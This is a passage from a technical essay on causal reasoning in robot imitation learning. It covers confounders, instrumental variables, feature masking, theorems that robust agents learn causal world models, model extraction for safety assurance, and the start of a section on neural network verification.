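P(prize in box 1 | A = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

so it predicts the prize with certainty, and it would have been just as certain about box 2. If the model treats the choice as an intervention, the choice carries no information about where the prize is. Each arrangement keeps its probability of 1/2, and

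P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The first calculation weights each arrangement θ by P(θ | a), and the second weights it by P(θ). The two formulas for the remote-controlled arm differed in the same way.

We can't tell from the recordings which calculation is right. Ortega and colleagues point out that the answer would be 1 if the choice came first and fixed the arrangement. For example, an assistant could wait for the choice and then slip the prize into that box. The recordings would look the same, with a prize in every opened box. We need to know what causes what before we can say whether the model will always find a prize or will find a frog half the time.

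### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

Ortega and colleagues call the first calculation a self-delusion. They use a five-armed gambling machine to show that it can reinforce itself over a series of decisions. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but makes mistakes, pulling it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose a model of this expert initially gives arm 3 a 20% chance of being the best, then pulls it and wins nothing. If the model counts its own pull as evidence, the probability rises to 60% before the result is in and falls to 33% after the failure, which is still higher than it was at the start. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, only the failure counts as evidence, and the probability drops to about 8%.

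In three printed runs of 20 rounds, the model that conditioned on its own actions settled on the best arm once and on a wrong arm twice. The model that treated its actions as interventions ended up mostly choosing the best arm in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the difference.

The result resembles the copycat problem, since in both cases a controller repeats itself. But Spencer and colleagues argued that copying could in principle disappear with enough data and a flexible enough network. Self-delusion affects even a model that has learned the demonstrations perfectly, so more of the same demonstrations won't remove it.

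An expert who is available during training can remove it. As in DAgger, the model acts and the expert then says what they would have done. Recordings can't replace the expert. If the model opens box 2 in a round where the expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what was in box 2. Using a round in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help either, because in that round the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone and wrote that any solution would need assumptions about the hidden variable.

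They also limit their argument. If the boxes were made of glass, the model would see the arrangement and its choice would add no information, so conditioning and intervening would give the same answer. They expect the delusion to be negligible in many domains where observations give enough information about the task and the expert's intentions. A VLA that receives a written instruction and sees the whole workspace often has that information, but not if the demonstrators knew something the cameras missed, such as which of three closed drawers holds the tape.

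### Which experts a learner can imitate

Drones that film a highway from above record the speeds and positions of cars but not their tail lights, which human drivers also use. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) turns this into an example in which every variable is 0 or 1. The right acceleration depends on the traffic situation and on the tail light of the car in front. The expert sees both and always earns the full reward of 1. The expert's choice looks random in the recordings, with even odds in every traffic situation, because it also depends on the unrecorded tail light. A clone that reproduces the recorded frequencies perfectly therefore chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average. No rule that uses only the traffic situation can do better in this example.

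Zhang and colleagues then ask when a learner can match an expert who sees more than it does. They assume that the causal graph is given and that the recordings don't include the reward. They call the expert imitable if the recordings determine a policy that matches the expert's reward in every causal model with that graph.

Their first theorem shows that cloning the expert's action frequencies works if the learner sees every direct cause of the expert's action and no hidden variable influences both the action and another variable in the graph. Spencer and colleagues placed de Haan's experiments in this easy case.

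The second theorem uses the graph with all arrows leaving the action deleted, so that the action no longer affects anything. Any remaining connection between action and reward must run through common causes. The expert is imitable if and only if the learner can observe a set of variables, unaffected by the action, that blocks all of these connections. On the highway, the tail light influences both the driver's action and the reward, and the learner can't observe it, so imitation fails. If drivers reacted to the tail light but it made no difference to the reward, the clone could safely ignore it and match the recorded frequencies.

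This criterion uses only the graph. Zhang and colleagues show that the frequencies in the recordings sometimes make imitation possible even when the graph alone does not guarantee it. But the developer still has to supply the graph, and *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats that as a strong assumption. For a kitchen robot, somebody would have to list everything that affects the outcome and that the demonstrators might have reacted to.

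### Recovering the expert's rule with instrumental variables

Economists have long used instrumental variables to deal with hidden confounders. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives an example in which airline prices and ticket sales both rise in the holiday season, so an algorithm might learn that higher prices increase sales. Fuel prices can be used to correct this error because they affect ticket prices, don't depend on holiday demand, and affect sales only through ticket prices. The changes in ticket prices that follow fuel prices therefore show how ticket prices affect sales. Any variable with these three properties can serve as an instrument.

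Shao and colleagues address noise that affects both the state and the action but that neither the expert nor the learner observes. They use the older part of the history in the demonstrations as an instrumental variable.

In an invented example, a drone has drifted s metres to the side, and the expert's rule is to move it back by s. The drift is s = z + u, where z is the drift before a gust and u is what the gust adds in its first step. In its second and last step, the gust adds another u to the movement that the log records as the action. The values of z and u are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

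| Earlier drift z | Gust u | Drift s = z + u | Recorded action a = −s + u |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

A clone is fitted to the last two columns, where a drift of +2 goes with an action of −1, a drift of 0 with an average action of 0, and a drift of −2 with an action of +1. It learns a = −s/2 and corrects only half of every drift, however many recordings it gets. We can instead use the instrument z to average over the gusts first. In the rows with z = +1, the average drift is +1 and the average action is −1. In the rows with z = −1, the signs are reversed. These averages give a = −s, which is the expert's rule.

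In general, the method looks for the policy π that satisfies

E[ a(t) − π(h(t)) | h(t−k) ] = 0

where h(t) is the history up to time t and k is the number of steps after which the noise has no further connection with its earlier values. A first model learns to generate the current history and action from the history k steps earlier. A neural network then learns the policy from the generated pairs, in which the recent noise averages out.

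The method assumes that the noise fades within k steps and that it adds to the expert's intended action, as the gust does. If the noise entered another way, the recordings would give only upper and lower bounds on the answer. The developer must also know k, or at least a value that is large enough. A very large k weakens the instrument, however, because the distant past is only weakly related to the present. Shao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the expert, and report that their method outperformed earlier causal methods in simulations, including standard robot tasks. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) replaces part of the guesswork with a statistical test that identifies a valid instrument.

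The history also helps the learner infer things that the expert saw but the learner can't. A learner on the highway never sees a car's tail light, but if the car has been slowing for half a second, the light is probably on. Shao and colleagues therefore aim for the expert's average action given the history, which is the best a learner can achieve without the missing variable. Hidden variables are thus a reason to give a controller a long history, but cloned controllers trained on a modest number of demonstrations often get worse when they receive one.

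### Removing nuisance variables from camera images

Other methods address only visible features and try to stop a network from using those that didn't cause the expert's actions. The mask search of de Haan and colleagues did this with up to 50 numbers per image. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* applies the same search to a modern robot controller, the Action Chunking Transformer, which predicts a sequence of movements at once. Its system, Causal-ACT, encodes each camera image as 153,600 numbers (512 × 15 × 20) and attaches a switch to each one. As before, training sets the switches at random, and trial runs then select the best setting.

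In the red-cube transfer task, removing six irrelevant cubes was a mild change to the scene, but it caused a drastic drop in performance. The cubes had been in the same places throughout training.

| Controller | Completed transfers without the irrelevant cubes |
|---|---|
| Standard network | 23% |
| Standard network, trained with irrelevant cubes that varied | 34% to 91% |
| Causal-ACT | 82% |
| Causal-ACT with a random switch setting | 48% |
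| Causal-ACT with every switch on | 2% |

With the irrelevant cubes in place, the standard network succeeded 89% of the time and Causal-ACT 96%, so the method nearly closes the gap without new demonstrations. But the search for causes doesn't explain all of the improvement, because a random setting already more than doubles the standard network's success rate. This suggests that training under random masking makes the network less dependent on any single feature.

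The 2% arose because the network never trained with all of the switches on. Each training setting came from 153,600 independent coin tosses, so practically every one had very close to half of the switches on. The search therefore compares settings that each keep about half of a large, overlapping set of features, rather than settings that keep the red cube and drop the others. The reward from trial runs can separate the red cube from the irrelevant cubes only if the irrelevant ones change between runs, since a controller that relies on cubes that never move will do perfectly well.

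At its best, varying the cubes during training worked even better than Causal-ACT. The success rate was 91% when the number of irrelevant cubes varied evenly between one and six, but 34% when there were always six, in different positions and colours. This is consistent with the case for causal models, because a developer who moves the cubes at random is performing an intervention and has to know beforehand that those cubes don't matter. But a developer who knows this may not need a graph search to use it.

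Human eyes offer another way to obtain the knowledge. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where experts looked while they played 15 Atari games and drove in the CARLA driving simulator. For each frame, they turned the gaze points into a map of bright spots, including fainter spots for where the expert had just looked and was about to look. They then added a term to the cloning loss:

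L = L(cloning) + λ · L(gaze)

The gaze term penalises differences between this map and a map of where the network's last image-processing layer is most active. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The controller needs no eye tracker after training.

Over the 15 games, the average score was 13% higher than with plain cloning. With the previous action displayed on the screen, the trap de Haan and colleagues devised, the gain was 27%. In the driving simulator it was about 8%, on both training routes and new ones. The figures of 179% and 76% in the paper's abstract compare the size of this improvement with that of other methods' improvements.

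In some games, gaze training recovers only part of the lost score. In Q*bert, the displayed action cut the clone's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze training raised it to 5,840. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a controller trained this way would ignore nuisance variables completely if the expert's gaze never responded to them and the network's internal encoding could be reconstructed from the gaze map. They concede that experts do get distracted, which violates the first condition. The second also fails, because an encoding that contained only gaze would hold too little information to act on. Gaze training also only teaches the network where to look, so it does not address the copycat problem, in which the misleading information comes from earlier time steps.

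Pfrommer and colleagues test for causal influence by choosing where each demonstration starts, which engineers can often do anyway. In the middle of a run, almost all variables are correlated because they share a past. At the first step, the only past is the starting state, and if the experimenter draws that state at random, no hidden cause can link it to anything. If a randomly drawn starting variable then predicts something, the variable must influence it.

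The algorithm keeps an observed feature if some variable of the starting state predicts both that feature and one of the expert's next few actions. Otherwise it masks the feature. For example, it masks the dashboard light because nobody has braked at the first step, so the light is unrelated to the randomly drawn distance to the pedestrian. It keeps the pedestrian's image because both the image and the expert's braking depend on that distance.

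Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm never masks a feature that the expert uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert's rule doesn't change over time and that the expert isn't fooled by irrelevant features. The method is also safer than searching for a mask through trial runs, because it doesn't have to test controllers that lack features they need. However, it leaves some nuisance variables unmasked. An object's shadow would pass the test, for example, since the object's position determines both the shadow and the expert's action.

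Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two simple simulations, a cart that balances a pole and a two-jointed arm that reaches for a dot. The images in both simulations contained a marker showing the previous action. On the cart, the masked controller did almost as well as one whose developers had covered the marker by hand. On the arm, a gap remained between the two controllers, which Pfrommer and colleagues attribute to an encoder that had not fully separated the marker from the rest of the image. Outside a simulator, drawing starting states at random from all possible states would be difficult for an arm and unacceptable for a car among pedestrians.

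### Planning with a hand-built model

A developer can write down the causal model and let the robot plan with it, instead of improving a cloned network. *A Causal Bayesian Network and Probabilistic Programming Based Reasoning Framework* (Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues, 2024) does this for a robot that stacks blocks. Its graph has nodes for the true state of the tower, the robot's noisy observation of it, the action, and the errors in seeing and placing. A physics simulator turns one state of the tower into the next.

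To place a block, the robot considers a grid of 25 positions. For each position a, it estimates the probability that the tower will stand given do(A = a), using 50 samples that vary the true positions of the blocks and the placement error. It discards positions with a probability below 80% and aims for the middle of the rest. Cannizzaro's group had measured the errors beforehand. For blocks 7.5 cm wide, the placement error had a standard deviation of about 1.6 cm.

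In 500 simulated attempts, Cannizzaro and colleagues' system kept the tower standing 94.2% of the time, compared with 74.4% for a robot that always aimed at the centre of the top block. Without placement error, the success rates were 100% and 70%. The team also ran the system on a physical robot without retuning it.

These results show the value of a good physics model with realistic errors, but they are weaker evidence for the value of the causal part. The robot chose every placement itself, based on observations included in the model, so no hidden variable could have influenced both the choice and the outcome. Conditioning and intervening therefore give the same answer, and an ordinary physics-based planner with the same error estimates would have made the same choices. The experiment also avoids the hardest problem for end-to-end controllers, which is translating camera images into the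 variables of the graph. Standard software computed the blocks' positions from printed markers on them.

The causal notation could be more useful in related applications. CAR-DESPOT, an earlier system by Cannizzaro and Kunze, combines a causal model with a planner that looks several steps ahead, for environments that do contain confounders. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro used a causal network to explain and prevent failures in block stacking. Cannizzaro and colleagues object that this network had no variables for the number of blocks or their physical properties, so any change in the task meant retraining. An explicit model has its clearest advantage in diagnosis, because questions such as "would the tower have stood if the block had gone two centimetres to the left?" are counterfactual. Answering them requires fully specified mechanisms, which Cannizzaro and colleagues leave to future work.

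### Networks that developers call causal

Some developers claim to get causal structure from the network's design alone. In 2021, Vorbach and colleagues argued this for certain continuous-time networks, whose internal state follows a differential equation. They reported that these networks steered simulated drones robustly in tasks where other networks with memory failed.

In the brake-light example, a continuous-time network trained on the recordings minimises the same loss as any other network, and the light predicts the expert's braking just as well. The differential equation describes how the network's internal state responds to its inputs, but it contains no information about which inputs caused the expert to brake. A design can make some solutions easier to learn than others, and that may well be why the drones flew better. But whether the easier solution is the causal one depends on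 the task, so "causal by construction" is an overstatement.

The word "causal" has yet another meaning in work on world models, where it often describes any model that predicts each moment only from earlier ones. A transformer gets this property from a mask that hides the future, whatever it has learned. The prize-or-frog model also has it, since it predicts the choice first and then the outcome, but it is still wrong about what happens when it makes the choice itself. A world model trained on recordings should be called causal in the stronger sense only if somebody has checked its predictions for actions that the people in the recordings would not have taken in the same situation.

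### Obstacles and replies

The most serious obstacle is that pixels are not causal variables. A driver brakes because of a pedestrian, who appears in different pixels from one frame to the next. Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover variables like "distance to the pedestrian" from raw data, but here too the data do not determine the answer. Suppose that two independent quantities, each with a bell-shaped distribution of the same width, generate all the images. If we rotate the pair, so that each new quantity is a mixture of the old ones, the new pair has the same distribution and can generate the same images. We therefore cannot tell from the images which pair is the original.

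*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* accepts that such a separation is almost impossible without built-in biases, but argues that causal methods don't need it. It proves that the function from the true causes to the expert's action is well defined even when the observed features influence each other. This result is useful, but it doesn't show how to switch off an irrelevant cube when the same numbers also encode the red one. The other reply is to bring in outside information, as the random starting states, the experts' gaze and the printed markers do. Each works in its own setting, but none yet covers an ordinary street or kitchen.

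The number of possible causal graphs also grows quickly with the number of variables, and ten variables allow about 4 × 10^18. Finding only which inputs cause the action is a much smaller problem, but Causal-ACT has 153,600 inputs. The regression avoids having to try every mask, but estimating a separate coefficient for each input would still take at least 153,600 trial runs. The Causal-ACT paper lists a more efficient search as future work. A developer could reduce the number of variables by working with objects instead of image features, but that brings back the problem of finding the objects.

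Richens and Everitt have proved that an agent that performs well enough under a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, so a sceptic might also ask why anyone should build one in. Supporters of explicit models can answer that the range has to include the changes that matter, and that an engineer can't inspect or correct a model that nobody can locate inside the network.

Finally, a correct causal graph doesn't prove that a controller is safe. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that a controller that always outputs the same action is perfectly robust to nuisance variables, but a car driven this way would crash. The graph shows which variables matter, but not whether the controller responds to them correctly or how large its errors can get.

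A causal model can supply the closed-loop dynamics f for a proof, but a guarantee also needs bounds on the error in f. The block-stacking system had no such bounds. Its designers assumed that the camera's position error was equally large in every direction and zero on average. They measured an error along one axis more than three times as large as along the others, but kept the assumption because it made little difference to the results. The tower still fell in 29 of the 500 attempts. With 50 independent samples per placement, a collapse with a 1% chance of happening would appear in none of the samples about 60% of the time.

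## The case that broad competence already implies a causal model

Shortcuts fail when conditions change. A car that brakes for its own dashboard light drives badly once the light no longer coincides with a hazard, so a controller that drives well in all sorts of conditions can't be relying on the light. The argument is that if conditions vary enough, only a controller that responds to the real causes can do well in all of them. Large-scale, diverse training would then achieve what others want to achieve with hand-built graphs. The red-cube experiment gives this some support, since at its best, varying the irrelevant cubes during training worked better than searching for causes.

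Tesla is making an engineering bet of this kind. According to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a notice of a keynote by its vice-president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, the company's driving system is a single end-to-end network that uses only cameras, and Tesla is adapting the same model for its humanoid robot, Optimus. A company can make that bet without any opinion about causal models, because it only needs the network to work. The stronger claim, that a broadly competent controller must contain a causal model, comes from theorists, several of them at Google DeepMind.

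### Theorems about robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024) formalized the intuition in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They consider an agent (anything that chooses actions) that makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how well the decision turned out. A causal model generates the situation, and the agent may see only some of the model's variables.

Local interventions then change the situation. Each one replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone, such as fixing a variable at 1 or moving an object ten centimetres to the left. A mixture applies each of several local interventions with a set probability. The agent learns which mixture is in force and picks a policy for it. Its regret is the best achievable expected utility minus its own.

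Richens and Everitt prove three things:

- **Theorem 1.** For almost all decision problems of this kind, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility.
- **Theorem 2.** If the agent has regret of up to δ, its policies still determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may miss weak causal links.
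- **Theorem 3.** Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out the optimal policy under any such intervention, for any utility that depends on the model's variables. Small errors in the model lead to proportionately small regret.

"Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases. For example, if X affects only how widely Y scatters, and the agent's utility depends only on Y's average, then the agent's decisions don't depend on X and its behaviour can't reveal X's effect. The theorems also assume that the best decision depends on how likely different situations are, and that the decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects the utility. The second assumption holds for classifying an image but not for driving a car.

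### How a switch in behaviour reveals a probability

Suppose that a hidden variable X equals 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise equals 0. The agent has to name its value, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An optimal agent names 0. Now an experimenter forces X to 1 with probability q, otherwise leaves it alone, and tells the agent what q is. X then equals 1 with probability

q + (1 − q) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8q

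The agent should switch its answer from 0 to 1 when this passes one half, which happens at q = 0.375. An observer who doesn't know the original probability p can raise q gradually, note where the agent switches, and solve q + (1 − q)p = 1/2:

p = (1/2 − q) / (1 − q) = 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2

An agent with some regret may switch early or late. With an allowed regret of 0.1, the agent may give either answer when the expected utilities of the two answers differ by at most 0.1. This holds for q between 0.3125 and 0.4375, so the inferred p could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.27. With a regret of 0.01, the range shrinks to about 0.19 to 0.21.

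The same method can test whether one thing causes another. Suppose a warehouse robot must predict before each trip whether its wheels will slip, and its logs show that slipping is correlated with a wet floor. Water may make the wheels slip, but a skidding robot may also spill its load and wet the floor. In the first set of trips, the experimenter wets the floor before each trip and forces a slip with probability q. If the robot switches its prediction at q = 0.167, the formula above implies that its wheels slip on 40% of trips over a wet floor. In the second set, the experimenter keeps the floor dry and the robot switches at q = 0.474, which implies 5%. Since the experimenter decided when the floor was wet, the difference means that a wet floor causes slipping. If the correlation came only from spills, the robot would switch at the same q in both sets.

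The general proof works backwards in this way from the utility to its causes, and then to their causes. It recovers relations between variables that the agent never observes, even though the observer sees only the agent's decisions.

This doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the observer here watches an agent respond to interventions instead of relying on recordings. Together, the two results imply that if the training data don't determine the causal model, no training method can turn those data into a controller that adapts to all of these changes, however big the network is. Richens and Everitt make this point about learning to predict labels from features. The joint distribution of the two generally doesn't reveal which causes the other, so a learner with only that distribution isn't guaranteed to adapt to changes in both.

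Diversity in the training data therefore helps to the extent that it provides causal information. Moving irrelevant cubes at random provides some, but another million hours of driving by the same people in the same conditions may add very little.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without an internal one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that agents that are good at a wide range of long tasks must have an internal model. In their set-up the agent acts repeatedly and its actions change the state, which is much closer to a robot's closed loop than the single decision in the 2024 theorems is.

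The argument assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent has at least two actions, sees the full state and doesn't act at random. Each of its goals is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability.

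Let p be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate p̂ with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

We again get the estimate by finding where the agent switches its choice. Suppose we want to know the probability p that a gripper picks up a certain cup. We ask the agent to make ten attempts and let it choose as its goal either succeeding at most r times or succeeding more than r times. The agent can't influence the outcome of an attempt, so it should choose whichever goal is more likely. If p is 0.8, an optimal agent chooses "more than r" for every r up to 7, and at r = 7 that goal has a 68% chance. From r = 8 it chooses "at most r", which at r = 8 has a 62% chance. A switch at 8 therefore implies that p is between about 0.74 and 0.84. Longer series of attempts give narrower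 ranges.

How much an agent must encode depends on n and on p. For δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is:

| Maximum depth n | p = 0.2 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.015 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.0015 |

The errors in the last column are smaller in absolute terms, but each exceeds the probability itself. An agent could satisfy the theorem at depth 1,001 while assigning zero probability to an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect agents need not learn low-probability transitions. For a robot, such transitions include a glass slipping from the gripper or a child stepping out from behind a van, so the theorem is least informative about the events a safety guarantee most needs to cover.

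*World Models in Pieces* (2026) similarly suggests that agents may need an accurate model only of the transitions that determine whether a task succeeds. These may not include the transitions that determine whether somebody gets hurt.

Agents that pursue only immediate goals may not need a model at all. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for one-step goals, its policy gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

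They also tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. The average error in the extracted model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent did well on average. This suggests that extraction can work with agents that are competent on average, at least in a very small world.

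Even a perfect transition function contains less than the causal model in the 2024 theorems. It gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, so it predicts the effects of the robot's own interventions. But if two variables, such as floor wetness and wheel slip, change within the same time step, the function doesn't generally determine which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. A household robot that can do any chore in one kitchen may therefore lack the knowledge it would need after the kitchen is remodeled.

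### Random actions and partial views

Real robots don't see the full state, and many controllers choose actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to both cases.

For agents that randomise, the proof requires δ below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between two goals, one of which must come true, does at least half as well as the best possible agent, yet we can learn nothing about the environment from its choices. When δ is below one half, the agent has to favour the likelier goal whenever the difference in probability is large enough, so we can still locate the switch, though less precisely. For p = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the bound on the error rises from 0.06 to about 0.10.

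The extension to partial observability is odder because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, as it would to a robot with a covered lens. In the goals that the proof uses, only the first action requires knowledge, since it commits the agent to one of the two options. After that the agent can move at random, because random moves eventually reach every state and the goals have no deadline. It may achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that penalising slowness might make the theorem false.

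The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and every state produces the same observation, then the best policy doesn't depend on the dynamics, so the dynamics can't be recovered from it. This is a serious qualification for camera-driven robots, because a developer who wants a real cup put on the shelf but scores success from camera images is rewarding the robot for producing certain images. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the environment one could recover from an agent that is good only at goals about observations.

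The 2026 paper assumes less competence than the original in another respect. The 2025 proof uses goals that combine an enormous number of alternative sequences. Cifuentes shows that, for agents that don't randomise, choices between just two sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to log n / n.

### From theorem to robot

Richens and Everitt admit that their 2024 theorems exclude most control tasks, because a robot's actions affect its environment. They expected that others could remove this restriction, and Ceriscioli and Mohan did so in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). Their example is an industrial robot that handles tools, moves around and transforms products. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the related example of a self-driving car that alters the traffic flow around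 it. The restriction is therefore a much weaker objection than it was, although Ceriscioli and Mohan's extraction algorithm works from optimal policies, which real controllers don't have.

Another complaint is that the agent in the 2024 theorems learns about each intervention directly rather than through its own senses. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, a blog post about the paper, calls this unnatural. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that adapting to an unannounced change is strictly harder, so an agent that does so using only its senses must also have learned the causal model.

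The reply is correct, but it makes the theorem's premise harder to satisfy. In the example with X, an agent that doesn't learn q and can't see X has to give the same answer for every q, so it will be badly wrong for some of them. A robot with ordinary cameras has a similar problem with changes its cameras can't detect, such as wear on a brake pad or extra weight inside a box.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorems assume competence under every listed change, which someone would have to show for any given robot. Showing it means measuring regret, the gap between the robot's performance and the best possible performance, and we generally need to know the causal model to calculate the best possible performance under each intervention. An engineer who could set each variable to each value to run the tests could also learn the causal model directly by watching what happened. The theorems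 are therefore a poor way to establish that a particular robot has a causal model.

Ordinary testing doesn't fill the gap either. Testing Lechner and colleagues' driving networks only in summer and winter would have missed the weaknesses that almost all the networks showed in other conditions.

The theorems are more useful in reverse. If a controller's behaviour doesn't encode some causal fact that matters to its task, as with the car that relied on its dashboard light, there must be a change in conditions under which it performs noticeably worse than it could. A developer can infer from this that the weakness exists, but not which change would expose it.

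Supporters can instead make a weaker claim, which seems more plausible for real robots. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of changes still encode part of the causal model. A controller that works with any arrangement of irrelevant cubes presumably encodes that those cubes don't matter, though it may encode nothing about lighting or friction. But then competence in some conditions is evidence about those conditions only, and the developer still has to decide which conditions to vary.

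### Recoverable and inspectable models

The theorems establish that the agent's policy determines a model in much the way that a large number determines its prime factors, which nobody can read off its digits. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, and they do not claim that the agent uses it to plan.

*An Illustrated Summary* makes this point against the 2024 paper. The questioner supplies the list of variables that the extraction algorithm needs. If we questioned the same agent about health in terms of salt intake and blood pressure, and then in terms of diet and cardiovascular risk, we would recover two different causal models. Calling either one the agent's own world model would be misleading, because the agent's way of dividing up the world may resemble neither.

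An engineer who wants to correct a controller's mistaken belief about wet floors needs to find where the network represents that belief. Some evidence suggests that networks do contain such representations. Richens and Everitt point to a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. However, those researchers knew in advance to look for the state of 64 squares, and there is no similar list of what a network might represent about a street.

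Extraction from behaviour also needs a list, which quickly gets long. A world with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million transition probabilities, each of which needs its own series of questions. Five objects on a table, with 100 possible positions each, make 10 billion states. The questions are also strange. One could type "pick up the cup ten times and succeed at most seven times" into a VLA, but its response would be informative only if the VLA were competent at such goals.

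### Extraction as a route to assurance

The best argument for taking these theorems seriously in safety work is that they suggest a way to get an accurate model of the world. Guarantees of the type that Dalrymple and colleagues describe need such a model, and nobody knows how to write one for a busy street. Richens and colleagues expect the abilities of model-free agents to outgrow our ability to model the environments they work in. If so, we could try to extract the model from the agent. The extracted model would get more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks, which is also when Richens and colleagues expect problems such as reward hacking to become important.

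In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) made this more practical for one class of agents. Many controllers trained by reinforcement learning estimate the value of each action, which is the total reward they expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. This value must equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Q-learning, a standard training method, adjusts the values until they fit the environment, whereas Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, holds the values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until it fits them.

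A single goal is often not enough to determine the agent's model. If an action might lead to room A or room B and both are equally far from the goal, the action's value is the same however likely each room is. A second goal can reveal the probabilities. Suppose arriving in A has a value of 0.9 for that goal and arriving in B has a value of 0.5. If the agent values the action at 0.78, its values imply a 70% chance of ending up in A, because 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

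Letcher and colleagues tested this on agents in three small simulated tasks. In a grid of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the model almost perfectly when actions had deterministic outcomes, while the most random version required 20. Four goals were enough for Reacher, a simulated arm. The agent had trained only on reaching positions, but controllers trained entirely inside the extracted model could also reach particular speeds almost optimally. This is the best evidence so far that training on several goals can teach an agent more about its environment than those goals directly reward. However, these agents are very different from a VLA trained by cloning, which has no values to invert.

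Using an extracted model to certify the controller it came from also has a weakness, because the model inherits the controller's errors about the world. If the controller behaves as if wet floors grip as well as dry ones, the model will include that error, and a proof based on it will wrongly show that driving fast over puddles is safe. The error bounds don't help unless somebody has established δ independently, which again requires showing that the controller is competent.

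Engineers could instead treat the extracted model as a set of predictions to test. Checking how often wheels slip on a wet floor is easier than checking everything a robot might do over a year, and a wrong prediction would show what the controller has failed to learn. This could work for common events, but the extracted probability of a one-in-a-thousand event may be badly wrong even if the controller is nearly optimal, so engineers would have to get those figures from another source.

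## The case for proving properties of the network itself

Querying a trained controller about its environment gives the least reliable results for rare events. But developers know every weight in the network, so in principle they can calculate what it will do on every input in a large set, including inputs that no test drive would produce. Programs that attempt this are called verifiers.

A verification query consists of a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of forbidden outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the claim to prove as

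Φ(x) ∉ S for every x in X

A verifier can prove the claim, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output is forbidden), or stop without an answer. It is sound if every claim it reports as proved is true, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) supplied what became a standard test case, an early prototype of the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The prototype consists of 45 small networks. Each takes in the distance, direction and heading of another aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", and the system issues the one with the lowest score. In one query, X contains every situation in which the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. S contains every output that gives "clear of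 conflict" the lowest score. A proof would cover infinitely many encounters, however rare they are in practice.

### Why exact answers can take exponential time

The ACAS Xu networks are built from ReLU units, which compute relu(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active if it passes z on unchanged, and inactive if it outputs 0. Once we fix which units are active, the network becomes a linear function, and we can answer the query quickly with standard methods. But n units allow up to 2^n combinations, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

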